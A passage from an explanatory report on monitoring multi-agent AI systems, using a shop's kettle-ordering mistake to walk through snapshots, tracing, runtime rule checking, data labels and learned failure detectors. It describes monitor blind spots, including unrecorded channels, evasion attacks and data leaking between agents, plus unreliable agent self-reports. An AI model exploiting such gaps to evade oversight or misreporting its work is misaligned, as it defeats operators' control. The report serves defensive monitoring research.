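| 5 | The £30 reaches the ordering agent just ahead of the stock agent's marker | In transit: £30 |
| 6 | A marker reaches the email agent ahead of the £50, and its harness saves its balance and sends two markers | Email agent: £100 |
| 7 | The remaining markers arrive | Nothing |

The total is 400 + 70 + 30 + 100 = £600, as it should be. The £50 doesn't distort the total because it both left and arrived after the ordering agent's marker, so the snapshot doesn't include the transfer.

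The shop was never in this state. The ordering agent had already sent its £50 when the stock agent sent its £30, so the ordering agent never held £400 while the £30 was in transit. But neither transfer depended on the other, so they could have happened in the opposite order. The algorithm guarantees a state that could have occurred, given which events caused which. That is enough to check a total that should never change, or to detect a condition that stays true once it becomes true, such as every agent waiting for another, but not to find out whether two agents were both busy at 09:05.

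The guarantee holds only if every channel delivers its messages complete and in order. If the £50 overtook the marker, the email agent's harness would save a balance of £150 and the total would be wrong. Each snapshot also needs one marker per channel in each direction, so three agents that can all message each other need 6 markers, and 1,000 agents need 999,000. An operator of a large system would therefore want fewer direct channels or fewer snapshots.

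### Snapshots of AI agents

*Stateful Monitoring and Responsible Deployment of AI Agents* (Biswas, 2025) applies snapshots to agents that assign work to other agents. In such a system, even the orchestrator may lack access to its sub-agents' internal work, for reasons of privacy or autonomy. The system may also choose new agents during a run, so the list of participants can change.

The design gives each agent a log manager, which records messages and changes of state. An agent can be waiting, executing, suspended, cancelling, cancelled, terminated or compensating (offsetting work it has finished). The log shows whether an agent suspended itself or was suspended by its invoker. A monitor needs this distinction to check whether its own pause order took effect.

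Biswas assumes synchronised clocks instead of sending markers. A snapshot at time t consists of the logs of all the relevant agents up to t. A program finds those agents by reading the top agent's log, noting which agents it invoked, and doing the same with their logs, level by level. Because clocks never match perfectly, the program has to read the sub-agents' logs slightly further. If the ordering agent's log ends at 09:05:00 and the clocks may differ by two seconds, the program reads the stock agent's log up to 09:05:02.

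Such a snapshot answers some kinds of question better than others:

| Kind of query | Example in the shop | Does a snapshot answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Is the email agent suspended? | No snapshot needed, since that agent's log is enough |
| Composite | Have all three agents finished? | Yes, if the answer can't change back |
| Historical | How often has the owner paused the agents? | Yes, up to the time of the snapshot |
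| Relationship | What was the stock agent doing when the ordering agent bought the kettles? | Only if a snapshot caught that moment |

After the bad order, the shop's owner would most want to run the relationship query. With a link from the purchase to the step that caused it, the owner could answer a closely related question, which stock figure the purchase relied on, without a snapshot. Snapshots are therefore more useful for checking a system's present condition, and as a starting point for restoring it, than for explaining a particular mistake.

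Biswas presents a design and reports no experiment. The design assumes that each agent performs a single task and that someone has set the order of the tasks in advance. Both assumptions fit a fixed workflow much better than a team of agents that replans as it works. Synchronised clocks are realistic inside one company, but much less so when an agent belongs to a supplier that won't share its log. This is part of the problem that a proposed internet protocol for observing agents addresses.

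### Storage, delay and privacy

Records of agents can become large because a language model usually receives the whole history again at each step. If each step adds 500 words, the history is 50,000 words long after 100 steps. But a log that stores the full input of every model call holds 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 2,525,000 words, about 50 times as much. Storing each message once and referring to it by number removes most of the repetition, although the monitor then has to reassemble the history.

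Srikumar and Nguyen take the example of a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. They argue that keeping and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call would cost too much. They recommend recording less detail by default and more for high-stakes agents. They point to network security, where engineers learned to log perhaps one packet of data in a thousand.

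Kovrr's *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the danger of sampling with Dapper, Google's tracing system, which kept one trace in 1,024. That is enough to find a slowdown, because slowdowns recur, but it loses 99.9% of the records of who authorised an action. If the shop had 1,000 runs a day, 20 of them bad, it would keep the trace of a bad run about once every 51 days. Kovrr sells risk-management software and so has an interest in making this point, but the arithmetic is correct. The sensible compromise is to sample only the bulky text and keep identities, permissions and tool calls, which take up little space, for every run. A monitor can also read the full text as it arrives, and the harness can delete it a day later.

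Tracing can also delay monitoring, because tracing software normally sends a step's span only after the step ends, when its end time is known. In the kettle run, the span for the ordering agent's whole job would arrive last, after all 55 emails. A real-time monitor needs a separate record at the start of each step, or it will receive child spans before their parent span. The harness can save a record before each action or collect records and send them in batches. Saving before each action slows the agents slightly, but leaves a record even if the action crashes the machine. Batching lets the agents run faster, but the monitor receives each record later, and a crash can destroy the last few.

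Recording all of this creates a privacy risk. The email agent's messages contain customers' names and addresses, and a complete trace is a second copy that someone could steal or misuse. Srikumar and Nguyen want any shared trace format to specify from the start what developers log, who can read it and how long they keep it. OpenTelemetry's choice to make message content optional is understandable for the same reason. But without content, a trace of the kettle run would show only 60 successful steps and their durations. No monitor could find the mistake in it, because both the 5 and the word "cases" would be missing. Removing customers' details while keeping quantities and units would serve the shop better than leaving out all content.

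### Channels nobody thought to record

A trace covers only what somebody has instrumented, which means adding code to record it. If the harness records messages but not edits to shared files, thirty email agents that change the same customer list will appear to work independently. The snapshot algorithm also misses these edits, because it accounts only for messages between participants. Developers can handle a file they know about by treating it as another participant with its own log, but they can't do this for a channel they don't expect, such as the message board that agents built for themselves.

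The harness's actions need to be recorded too. In the failed Magentic-One runs where the harness printed an answer that no agent had written, a log of the agents alone would not have shown where the answer came from. The harness, rather than the agents, should write the log and store it where the agents can't edit it, because an agent's account of its own work may be wrong.

Recording at a lower level, such as all network traffic and all file changes, covers more unexpected channels, but the records are much harder to interpret. They may show that two agents changed the same file but not why. An operator can also compare the trace with records that the agents' system doesn't produce. The shop's owner could match the supplier's invoices against the purchases in the trace each evening. An invoice with no matching tool call would mean that kettles were bought through a channel the trace doesn't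 cover.

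## Can rules written in advance be enforced while agents run?

A program that receives the trace as it grows can check each new event against written rules. Computer scientists call this runtime verification, and engineers already use it for safety-critical systems and business processes. Some rules concern a single event, such as a cap of 100 kettles per order. Others concern the sequence of events, so the program has to store some information about the run so far.

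### From a sentence to a state machine

A monitor can enforce the rule "no outside email after reading a customer record unless approved" with a small state machine that tracks which of a few situations the agent is in, so it doesn't have to reread the whole run at every step. The agent starts in the state Clear. Reading a customer record moves it to Restricted, and the owner's approval then moves it to Approved. The table gives the next state for every combination of state and event.

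| Current state | Agent reads a customer record | Owner approves an email | Agent sends an outside email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Restricted | Clear | Clear |
| Restricted | Restricted | Approved | Violated |
| Approved | Restricted | Approved | Restricted |

If the email agent reads a record at 09:01, gets approval at 09:02 and emails the supplier at 09:03, it returns to Restricted. Another email at 09:04 would break the rule. A blocking monitor looks up the result before the harness sends the email, so it can refuse the request and leave the agent in Restricted.

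Whoever fills in the table has to make choices that the English sentence leaves open. In this table, an approval covers one email, and reading another record cancels it. An owner who wants an approval to last all day needs a different table.

After each event, the monitor returns one of three verdicts. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) defines a rule as violated if no continuation of the run could satisfy it, satisfied if every continuation would, and undecided otherwise. The email rule stays undecided as long as the agent complies, because the next email could break it. The rule "Send the owner a stock report" becomes satisfied when the report goes out, but nothing can violate it while the run continues.

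Alamdari and colleagues' monitor, TRAC, rewrites the rule after each step instead of using a table. If the rule is "pick something up and later put it down", only "put it down" remains after the pickup. The advantage is that a person can read the remaining rule, and the monitor can insert it into the agent's prompt.

Either kind of monitor needs yes-or-no facts about each event. A tool call shows whether an agent opened a customer record, but deciding whether the agent greeted someone warmly takes judgement. TRAC uses a language model for these small judgements and logic to check the order of events. In text simulations of truck deliveries, cooking and science experiments, Alamdari and colleagues found that TRAC with even small models beat the largest models judging whole logs on their own. The reference answers came from running TRAC on perfect facts, so TRAC could make a mistake only when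 it had a fact wrong.

The large models struggled mostly with sequences. On invented logs, smaller models began to lose accuracy when two related events were about 10 steps apart. Frontier models handled a simple rule well but lost accuracy on a complex one. The paper lists models from 2024 and 2025, so the gap may have narrowed since. But the logic can't correct a wrong fact, and the models got only 77% to 79% of the facts right in the truck delivery test, compared with 87% to 99% in the other tests.

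Checking the sequence takes on the order of microseconds per event, not counting any language model, according to *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026). But it can't replace checking the content. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), the sequence monitor missed a mismatch between a report's content and its classification, which the content monitor detected. The content monitor, which read only a report's text and destination, missed reports with a missing or out-of-date approval.

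### When one agent reads and another sends

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues) describes a monitoring framework that keeps a separate state machine for each agent. Suppose the shop also kept one for each of its agents. Mrs Patel's kettle is late, so the ordering agent reads her record and asks the email agent to have the supplier deliver to her home.

| Event | Ordering agent's state | Email agent's state |
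|---|---|---|
| The ordering agent reads Mrs Patel's record | Restricted | Clear |
| It messages her address to the email agent | Restricted | Clear |
| The email agent sends her address to the supplier | Restricted | Clear |

Neither machine reaches the Violated state, even though a customer's address has left the shop without approval. Each machine tracks its own agent correctly, so a more capable monitor on either agent wouldn't help, as with the secret project Titan.

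The owner could use one state machine for the whole run. It would catch this email, but once any agent had read a record, it would also block every outside email the owner had not approved. The email agent looks up customers in order to write to them, so the owner would have to approve all of its ordinary work.

A more precise solution is to attach the restriction to the data instead of the agent. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) labels each piece of data with who may observe it and which sources influenced it. Mrs Patel's record would carry the label "readable by the shop and Mrs Patel", and the ordering agent's message and the email agent's draft would inherit it. Before an email is sent, the monitor would apply a rule from *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that lets data leave only if every recipient may read it. The monitor would therefore allow an email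 to Mrs Patel but block the one to the supplier. The label would stay attached even if the agent reworded the message.

Labels are hard to track through a language model because it mixes everything it reads. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), developers can currently only assume that the output carries the labels of all the inputs. If the email agent has read 60 customers' records in one session, each draft carries all 60 customers' restrictions. No customer may read all 60 records, so the monitor would block every email. The shop could avoid this by starting a fresh copy of the email agent for each customer. Another approach keeps the data away from the model that plans the work. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called multi-CaMeL that passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

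Some evidence suggests that labels help when they pass between agents. In *SafeFlow*, Dai, Ying and colleagues (2026) consider a request that three agents split up, where one retrieves sensitive content, another rewrites it and the third sends it out. Their system copies labels along with every message and handoff. It holds back irreversible actions until it has checked the path from the data's source to the action against fixed rules. Across four collections of harmful tasks, the system reduced the share that succeeded from 69.3% to 12.7%. When only three of the seven labels could cross between agents, 22.8% succeeded. Attacks designed to evade the system succeeded 22.7% of the time.

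This protection raised the false-alarm rate from 0.8–2.2% to 4.6–7.2%, depending on the collection, and added an average of 8.8 seconds to each harmful run. The tests involved only 3 to 10 linked steps, far fewer than in a long run. The system also depends on a good trace. If the record of a handoff is missing, the labels stop there, and the system applies its rules to two events that appear unrelated.

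### Which rules can a monitor enforce by stopping a run?

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies the rules that a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a run and stop it. These are the safety properties, which forbid something bad from ever happening. Any breach happens at a definite step, and nothing afterwards can repair it. Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise two conditions for enforcing a rule this way. The sequence of actions must be enough to judge whether the run complies, and a run that complies must never have broken the rule along the way. The monitor can then stop the run just before an action that would break the rule.

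| Rule | Can stopping the run enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No outside email after reading a customer record unless approved | Yes | The monitor can stop the run just before the email |
| Tell every customer whose kettle is late | No | If the agents stop, the remaining customers hear nothing |
| Tell each of them within an hour | No | The monitor can detect a missed deadline but can't stop the clock |
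| A customer's past complaints must not affect the emails | No | Someone would have to compare the run with one in which the complaints differed |

Labels offer a partial answer for the complaints rule, because the monitor could use them to block any email from an agent that has read the complaints. This is a safety property, but it is stricter than the original rule because it could also block an email the agent would have written without reading the complaints.

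A monitor that can add or replace actions can enforce more. If a customer has heard nothing after 55 minutes, the monitor could send a standard notice, provided somebody has already written one and the mail server is working. An asynchronous monitor can't reliably enforce even the safety properties, because the email may have gone out before the monitor returns a verdict.

### Rules in practice

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a prepared action or tell the model to reconsider.

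Hand-written rules were tested in three settings, including simulated household robots and self-driving. With the rules, the robots carried out none of the dangerous instructions in any of the ten categories, compared with up to 78.57% in a category without them. Their completion of safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. A self-driving system using the rules obeyed traffic law in all eight scenarios. The checks took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while a typical run took 10 to 25 seconds.

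Wang, Poskitt and Sun report that the rules intercepted over 90% of a coding agent's unsafe programs. The agent tried to run 422 programs in response to risky requests, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. But 58 of the unflagged programs belonged to two categories in which the code didn't contain the intended flaw, and leaving out those categories raises the figure to 91%. The researchers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.

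These are good results for hazards that somebody has already described. The researchers wrote the rules from the test collections' descriptions of the risks, and a single rule about pouring liquids covered 96 cases. The tests therefore provide little evidence about hazards the rule writers did not anticipate.

### Predicting a violation

For some rules, waiting until the last step leaves the monitor too little time to intervene. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave a switched-on stove unattended for more than 10 minutes. The paper's monitor estimates how likely the robot is to break such a rule later and intervenes if the risk is too high.

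ProbGuard describes each moment by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of facts is a state. The system counts how often past runs went from one state to another. In the kitchen example, the robot was in the starting state 184 times and turned on the stove next 31 times, which gives that step a probability of 16.8%. The resulting model is a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one.

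A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the monitor uses the chain. Suppose the stove is on. While the robot is in the kitchen, there is an 80% chance that it finishes and turns the stove off, and a 20% chance that it leaves first. Once away, it has a 70% chance of returning in time and a 30% chance of staying away too long. The probability of remaining safe in each state is then:

safe(kitchen) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × safe(away)

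safe(away) = 0.7 × safe(kitchen) + 0.3 × 0

Solving these gives a 93% probability of never reaching the unsafe state when the robot is in the kitchen, and 65% when it is away from it. The operator chooses a threshold, and the monitor intervenes when the probability of remaining safe falls below it. With a threshold of 90%, the monitor would act as soon as the robot left the kitchen, while with 50% it would never act.

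The intervention can halt the agent or give it a new prompt containing the rule, the current state and the predicted risk. Wang, Wei and colleagues tested both options on simulated household tasks. They used a chain learned from 30 runs of each task, and the agent was GPT-4o mini, a small model.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
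| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Re-prompting cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept task completion at 80.4% of its original level. The strictest halting setting cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but about 87% of its runs ended without completing the task or reaching an unsafe state. Re-prompting gives the better balance for ordinary household tasks, though an operator might reasonably accept the halts if the unsafe state is a house fire.

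In the driving tests, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the longest warning from 15.84 to 38.66 seconds but also caused more false alarms. The monitor raised false alarms in none of the safe scenarios at 0.3, 75% of them at 0.5, and all of them at 0.7. At 0.3, however, it gave only 0.01 seconds of warning in one scenario. The driving software used no language model, so these figures may not carry over to agents.

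Thirty runs are also too few for the formal guarantee that Wang, Wei and colleagues derive, which would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs for household tasks. More runs would not fix a poor choice of facts. If the water has almost boiled away but no fact records this, the chain treats the situation like any other with the stove on.

Several agents would make this much harder. One agent described by five yes-or-no facts can be in up to 32 states, but three such agents can be in up to 32,768 combined states, most of which would never appear in 30 runs. The chain also comes from runs collected before deployment and doesn't update during use, so an operator who switches models would probably have to collect new runs.

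An extension of TRAC by Alamdari and colleagues avoids learning a chain. At each step, the system has the agent's own model generate several possible versions of the next three steps and counts how many break a rule. If the share is too high, the monitor can intervene in one of three ways:

- It generates five candidate actions and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It adds the part of the rule that still has to hold to the agent's prompt.
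- It replaces the action with one from a copy of the model whose only instruction is to obey the rules.

In every tested combination of model and environment, at least one of these methods reduced violations without a large loss in task performance. No single method was best everywhere, so an operator would have to try them out. The approach also needs several extra model calls at every step. Its forecasts do not account for new input that the agent receives during the predicted steps. This is a serious weakness in a multi-agent system, where the next message from another agent may cause the violation.

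### Approval deadlines and partial restrictions

Wang, Singhal and colleagues combine sequence rules with a graded response in MI9. In their example, a request for a bank transfer starts a 60-second timer, and MI9 reports a violation if no manager approves it in that time. If the bank has already sent the money, the rule detects the violation but doesn't prevent it, so the harness should hold the transfer until the approval arrives. They state that records arriving out of order can cause missed violations but never false alarms. That seems wrong for this rule, because a late record of a timely approval could make a permitted transfer look like a violation.

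When MI9 finds a problem, it chooses among four levels of containment:

| Level | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Everything, but a person checks high-risk decisions |
| Planning limits | Finish its current task, but not start new plans or change its goals |
| Tool limits | Use only some tools, or read data without changing it |
| Isolation | Continue in a controlled environment where its tools return realistic but simulated results |

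The levels are useful because an abrupt stop can do harm, for example by leaving a trading agent's deal half finished. MI9 also tracks which agents have delegated work to which others. If it takes a tool away from an orchestrator, it can take the same tool away from its sub-agents, so the orchestrator can't delegate the forbidden action.

In 1,033 simulated scenarios, MI9 detected 99.81% of violations but blocked only 57.8% of attempts. The better of two combinations of existing tools blocked 11.6%. This is weak evidence, because language models invented the scenarios, produced the logs and did the scoring. It suggests the design is coherent, but operators can't use the percentages to predict how well MI9 would work on real agents.

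### Who writes the rules?

All of these systems depend on someone deciding what counts as a violation. In ProbGuard, domain experts define the unsafe states and the facts that describe them. *SPA* (2026) points out that detailed policies can express limits that simple labels can't, but the protection then depends on each tool's policy being correct and complete. Developers can save work by reusing existing text. *VIGIL* (2026), for example, turns the documentation of agent skills (packaged instructions for particular kinds of task) into rules over whole sequences of tool calls, but these rules will miss any hazard the documentation doesn't mention.

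Language models can write rules too, but the rules can be too broad or too narrow. Wang, Poskitt and Sun had OpenAI's o1 model write rules in their rule language. Its rules caught 87.26% of risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For household robots, the researchers report that 95.56% of flags were correct and that the rules caught 70.96% of unsafe cases. However, o1's rule against unsafe pouring banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Another rule allowed heating a kettle full of wine, and a speed limit for fog and rain covered only the fast lane. A person could have corrected each of these rules quickly, so having a model draft rules and a person review them seems sensible.

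Alamdari and colleagues add that writing a rule also means choosing whose interests to prioritise. The shop's owner would readily write a rule against leaking customer data, because a leak could lead to a fine. Customers, who don't write the rules, might also want a limit on how many emails they receive each week.

The kettle order broke none of the rules in this section. The owner probably wouldn't have thought to require units on stock figures until the 55 surplus kettles arrived. Because such rules are hard to foresee, researchers also build monitors that learn from past runs without explicit rules.

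## How early can a learned monitor spot a failing run?

A learned monitor uses examples of earlier runs to determine what to flag. Some are anomaly detectors, which compare a run with normal ones. Others are language models that read the trajectory so far, or models of the graph of messages between agents. In the best test of timing, the monitor usually raised its alarm just after the mistake and rarely before it. An alarm at that point can save most of a long run, but it may be too late to stop the mistaken action.

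### Comparing a run with normal ones

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) detects anomalies across whole multi-agent systems. It uses a log of seven kinds of event: the application starts or ends, an agent starts or finishes, an agent calls its language model, an agent uses a tool, or an error occurs. From the log, it calculates 35 numbers for each agent's stretch of work, including how long the agent took, how much text it read and wrote, how many of its tool calls failed and how often it repeated an action. A separate program turns each text the agents produce into a list of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

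These numbers go into an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild the original from the compressed version. LumiMAS has one autoencoder for the measurements, one for the texts and one that combines the two. All of them train on normal runs only, so they rebuild normal runs well and unusual ones badly. The detector raises an alarm when the rebuilding error exceeds a threshold:

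error = average of (original − rebuilt)²

Suppose the shop's detector used only the number of tool calls. A normal run has 7 calls, which the autoencoder rebuilds as 6, for a squared error of 1. The kettle run has 57 (a stock query, a purchase and 55 emails). If the autoencoder rebuilds that as 9, the squared error is 48², or 2,304, and the alarm goes off.

By then, however, all 55 emails have gone out. LumiMAS scores the log of a whole run, using measurements that include the total duration and the length of the final output. Solomon and colleagues describe it as real-time because it decides in 0.057 seconds on average, but that counts only the time after the log is ready. They report no accuracy for unfinished runs, so we can't tell from the experiment how early LumiMAS could detect a problem.

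The LumiMAS paper tests its monitor on seven scenarios with teams of three to five agents. The failures included made-up facts, biased answers, false information in an agent's memory and malicious instructions on a web page. In each scenario, half of the 200 test runs contained a failure. The table shows average results over the seven scenarios for LumiMAS and for two language models that judged each agent's input and output.

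| Monitor | Recall | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LumiMAS, combined version | 76.8% | 26.7% | 75.0% | 0.06 seconds |
| GPT-4o mini | 83.8% | 36.2% | 73.8% | 9.3 seconds |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 40.3% | 70.6% | 8.4 seconds |

LumiMAS's main advantage is speed and cost, since it is barely more accurate than the small model and catches fewer failures. Both judges are old models that evaluated agents one at a time, so a newer model reading the whole run might do better.

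Accuracy varied widely around these averages, depending on the type of failure. LumiMAS correctly classified 94% of runs when a malicious web page sent agents into a loop, which shows up clearly in the measurements. When an agent's memory contained false information, LumiMAS was right 48% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. A variant that merged the measurements and the texts at an earlier stage raised this to 72%.

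If 20 of 1,000 daily runs were bad, LumiMAS would catch about 15 of them and raise 262 false alarms. Its explanation stage is meant to reduce the false alarms. A language model reads each flagged log and either assigns a type of failure or dismisses the alarm as harmless, and another agent then looks for the agent where the problem began. This stage removed about 60% of false alarms on average, which would leave roughly 105 a day. It took 7 to 13 seconds, and in a scenario where users fed the agents misinformation, it reduced recall from 90% to 75%. The explanations were decent (three experts gave them an average of 7.3 out of 10), but the classifier often mistook attacks for ordinary hallucinations.

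I would worry more about what happens when the agents change.

When Solomon and colleagues gave the agents in a trip-planning system a new weather tool, the monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 25% to 89%, because nearly every run now looked unusual. Rewording one agent's description raised it only to 27%. Retraining the monitor takes little more than an hour on an ordinary processor, but it needs fresh examples of normal runs. The original training used over 2,000 for each application. The operator also needs some known failures, since Solomon and colleagues set the alarm threshold using runs, half of which had failed.

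### Finding the mistake afterwards

A language model can look for mistakes directly rather than for unusual behaviour. Researchers first tried this on finished runs, which should be easier than real-time monitoring because the model can read the full record and is told that the run failed.

Early attempts to locate the error in a failed run did poorly. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failures from 127 multi-agent systems in a dataset, Who&When. Three experts marked the decisive error in each failure, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the exact step was right 14.2% of the time.

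GPT-4o was better at naming the agent when it was given the whole log at once, probably because it could compare all the agents, but it was usually better at finding the step when it was given one step at a time. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy in finding the step fell to nearly zero.

AgentRx, Microsoft's debugging tool, gives the model more help by writing checks for each run, based on the tools' specifications, any company policy and the steps so far (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, *AgentRx*, 2026). In one example, an agent reported that a shop had 11 T-shirt options. AgentRx wrote a check that counted the options in the tool's reply and compared the count with the agent's figure. A language model then reads the run and the failed checks, and picks the first failure from which the agents never recovered. A similar check on the kettle run could have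 compared the stock agent's "five kettles" with the database's five cases.

The table shows how often GPT-5 found the exact step by itself and with AgentRx's help, on 170 failed runs.

| Kind of run | Median length | GPT-5 alone | With AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 36 steps | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud service incidents | 3 steps | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One | 33 steps | 32.6% | 36.4% |
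| Mixed runs from earlier collections | 10 steps | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The figures for AgentRx are slightly inflated because each comes from the best of several configurations. The short runs also raise the 82.5% considerably, because they have few steps to choose from. For Magentic-One, the best basic method in 2025 found 8.8% of decisive errors without being given the task's correct answer. GPT-5 alone reached 32.6% on a sample of the same runs, so most of the improvement came without AgentRx's checks. Some of it may also have come from Barke and colleagues relabelling the runs under their own definition.

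Those labels are a problem for the whole field, because a monitor may be marked wrong for a correct answer when the label is uncertain. The experts who annotated Who&When spent 84 hours on the work and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations. Barke and colleagues describe a run in which the step marked in Who&When was not fatal. The orchestrator recovered by switching to another agent, and the run failed only after a later mistake about a file. Barke and colleagues' three annotators agreed closely, with an average kappa of 0.89, but this was measured on only 30 runs.

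AgentRx can also mistake a symptom for the cause. In one Magentic-One run, the orchestrator planned its next steps as if it had downloaded a PDF, though it had not. AgentRx instead identified the cause as a content filter that blocked the agents much later, at step 51. An operator who acted on that diagnosis would have changed the filter without fixing the orchestrator's error.

AgentRx generates its checks from the steps already taken, so a harness could run them while the agents work. But the model that makes the final diagnosis works from a complete run already known to have failed. Neither AgentRx's dataset nor Who&When contains successful runs, so neither can be used to measure how many false alarms a live monitor would raise.

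### Judging a run before it ends

*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) tests the real-time version of the task. After every turn, its monitor sees only the trajectory so far and must either let the run continue or raise an alarm that names the step where the run went wrong, the agent responsible and the reason. In the shop, a person reviewing the finished run would know about the 55 surplus kettles and could look for their cause. A monitor reading the stock agent's reply at 09:04 would have to decide whether "five kettles" was a mistake before anything had visibly gone wrong.

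Training such a monitor requires successful runs as well as failed ones. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues assembled 1,158 successful and 1,114 failed runs in mathematics, coding and web research. They kept a successful run only if its answer was correct, its tool calls had all worked and a language model judged that every turn served the task. The failed runs came from two sources:

- **Injected mistakes.** The researchers inserted a mistake into a successful run and kept the result if the run then failed. The label is the step they changed.
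- **Natural failures.** GPT-5.4 proposed possible decisive errors in five separate calls, and three further calls checked each proposal. A label needed two of the three to agree that the step existed, contained a real error, caused the failure and was the earliest such step.

They then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in two stages. The first stage used pairs of partial runs that differed by a single turn. One stopped just before the mistake, where the right verdict was to continue, and the other included the mistake, where the right verdict was an alarm. The second stage rewarded the model for naming the right agent and for getting close to the right step:

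step reward = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the number of steps between the model's answer and the label, and σ sets how quickly the reward shrinks as d grows. If σ is 1, the reward is 1 for an exact answer, 0.61 for an answer one step away and 0.01 for an answer three steps away. A false alarm or a missed failure loses a full point.

The test used 169 successful and 163 failed runs. The last two columns give the share of failed runs in which the monitor identified the right step on the same turn as the mistake, or by the next turn.

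| Monitor | False-alarm rate | Right step, same turn | Right step, within one turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight | 2.4% | 28.8% | 49.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.2% | 41.1% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.9% | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.8% | 33.7% | 37.4% |

AgentForesight is far less likely than DeepSeek-V4-Pro to interrupt a good run, but it is not faster. The main measure, Exact-F1, combines the share of failures a monitor located with the share of its alarms that named the right step. AgentForesight scored 66.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 46.6. The OpenAI and Anthropic models in the comparison, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both date from 2025, so a current frontier model might narrow the gap.

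The monitor mostly detects mistakes that have already happened, although the paper's title refers to "early failure prediction". It raised an alarm in 125 of the 163 failed runs. Only 3 of those alarms came before the labelled mistake, while 50 came on the same turn, 44 one turn later and 28 later still. DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised 30% of its alarms before the mistake, but it also flagged good runs so often that many of these early alarms were probably false alarms that happened to fall in a failed run.

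A delay of one turn is often acceptable. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the median fault came 18% of the way through, and the failing output appeared much later. But one turn after the stock agent's reply, the ordering agent may already have bought the kettles. To prevent this, the harness would have to hold each purchase until the monitor has judged the latest turn. AgentForesight takes about a second per verdict on a high-end graphics processor. That is a reasonable wait before a purchase but a long one before every database query.

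Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the alarms were useful. They cut each failed run off before the step the monitor had flagged, gave the agent the monitor's diagnosis and let it continue from there. With AgentForesight's alarms, 107 of the 163 runs then succeeded, compared with 98 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 72 for GPT-4.1. This is encouraging, but they report no comparison with retrying without a diagnosis, which would probably have rescued some runs too. The test also left out successful runs, so it doesn't measure the harm from interrupting them.

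### Injected mistakes may be easier to find

AgentForesight's lead is largest in the subjects where most of the mistakes were injected.

| Subject | Source of the failed runs | AgentForesight's Exact-F1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro's Exact-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | All 247 injected | 78.9 | 49.3 |
| Mathematics | 333 of 397 injected | 77.4 | 50.3 |
| Web research and similar tasks | 322 of 470 natural | 48.7 | 41.8 |

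Two of the paper's examples suggest a reason. In an injected coding failure, a tool reported that all tests had passed, and on the next turn the testing agent said the code had a bug. A monitor can spot that contradiction without understanding the code. In a natural failure, the question was where a hotel was located, and the search agent returned the hotel's name. The answer was relevant and factually plausible, so the monitor had to keep track of exactly what was asked.

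The subjects differ in other ways, so the table doesn't prove that injection explains the gap. Web research may be harder to judge, and the labels on its natural failures are less certain because language models assigned them. Still, an operator whose agents do open-ended work should expect results closer to the bottom row.

On Who&When, whose runs were not used in training, AgentForesight found the right step in 57.69% of cases, compared with 38.10% for GPT-4.1 and 37.21% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But these percentages can't all come from the same number of runs, since AgentForesight's fits 15 out of 26 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's fits 16 out of 43. If each model's score covers only the runs in which it raised an alarm, AgentForesight may have located no more mistakes than DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its alarms would still have been more precise, but the result would be much weaker evidence that it catches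 more failures in unfamiliar systems.

### Using the graph of messages

LumiMAS treats a run as a sequence of measurements and texts, and AgentForesight treats it as one long transcript. A graph model also uses who sent what to whom. Each agent is a point in the graph, and each message is an arrow from its sender to its recipient. For each agent, the model combines information about that agent with information about the agents that sent it messages, and repeats this for several rounds.

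A simplified version gives each agent a suspicion score between 0 and 1. In every round, an agent's new score is the average of its old score and its sender's. Suppose the stock agent scores 0.8 because its reply looks odd, while the other two agents score 0.2. The stock agent reports to the ordering agent, which instructs the email agent.

| | Stock agent | Ordering agent | Email agent |
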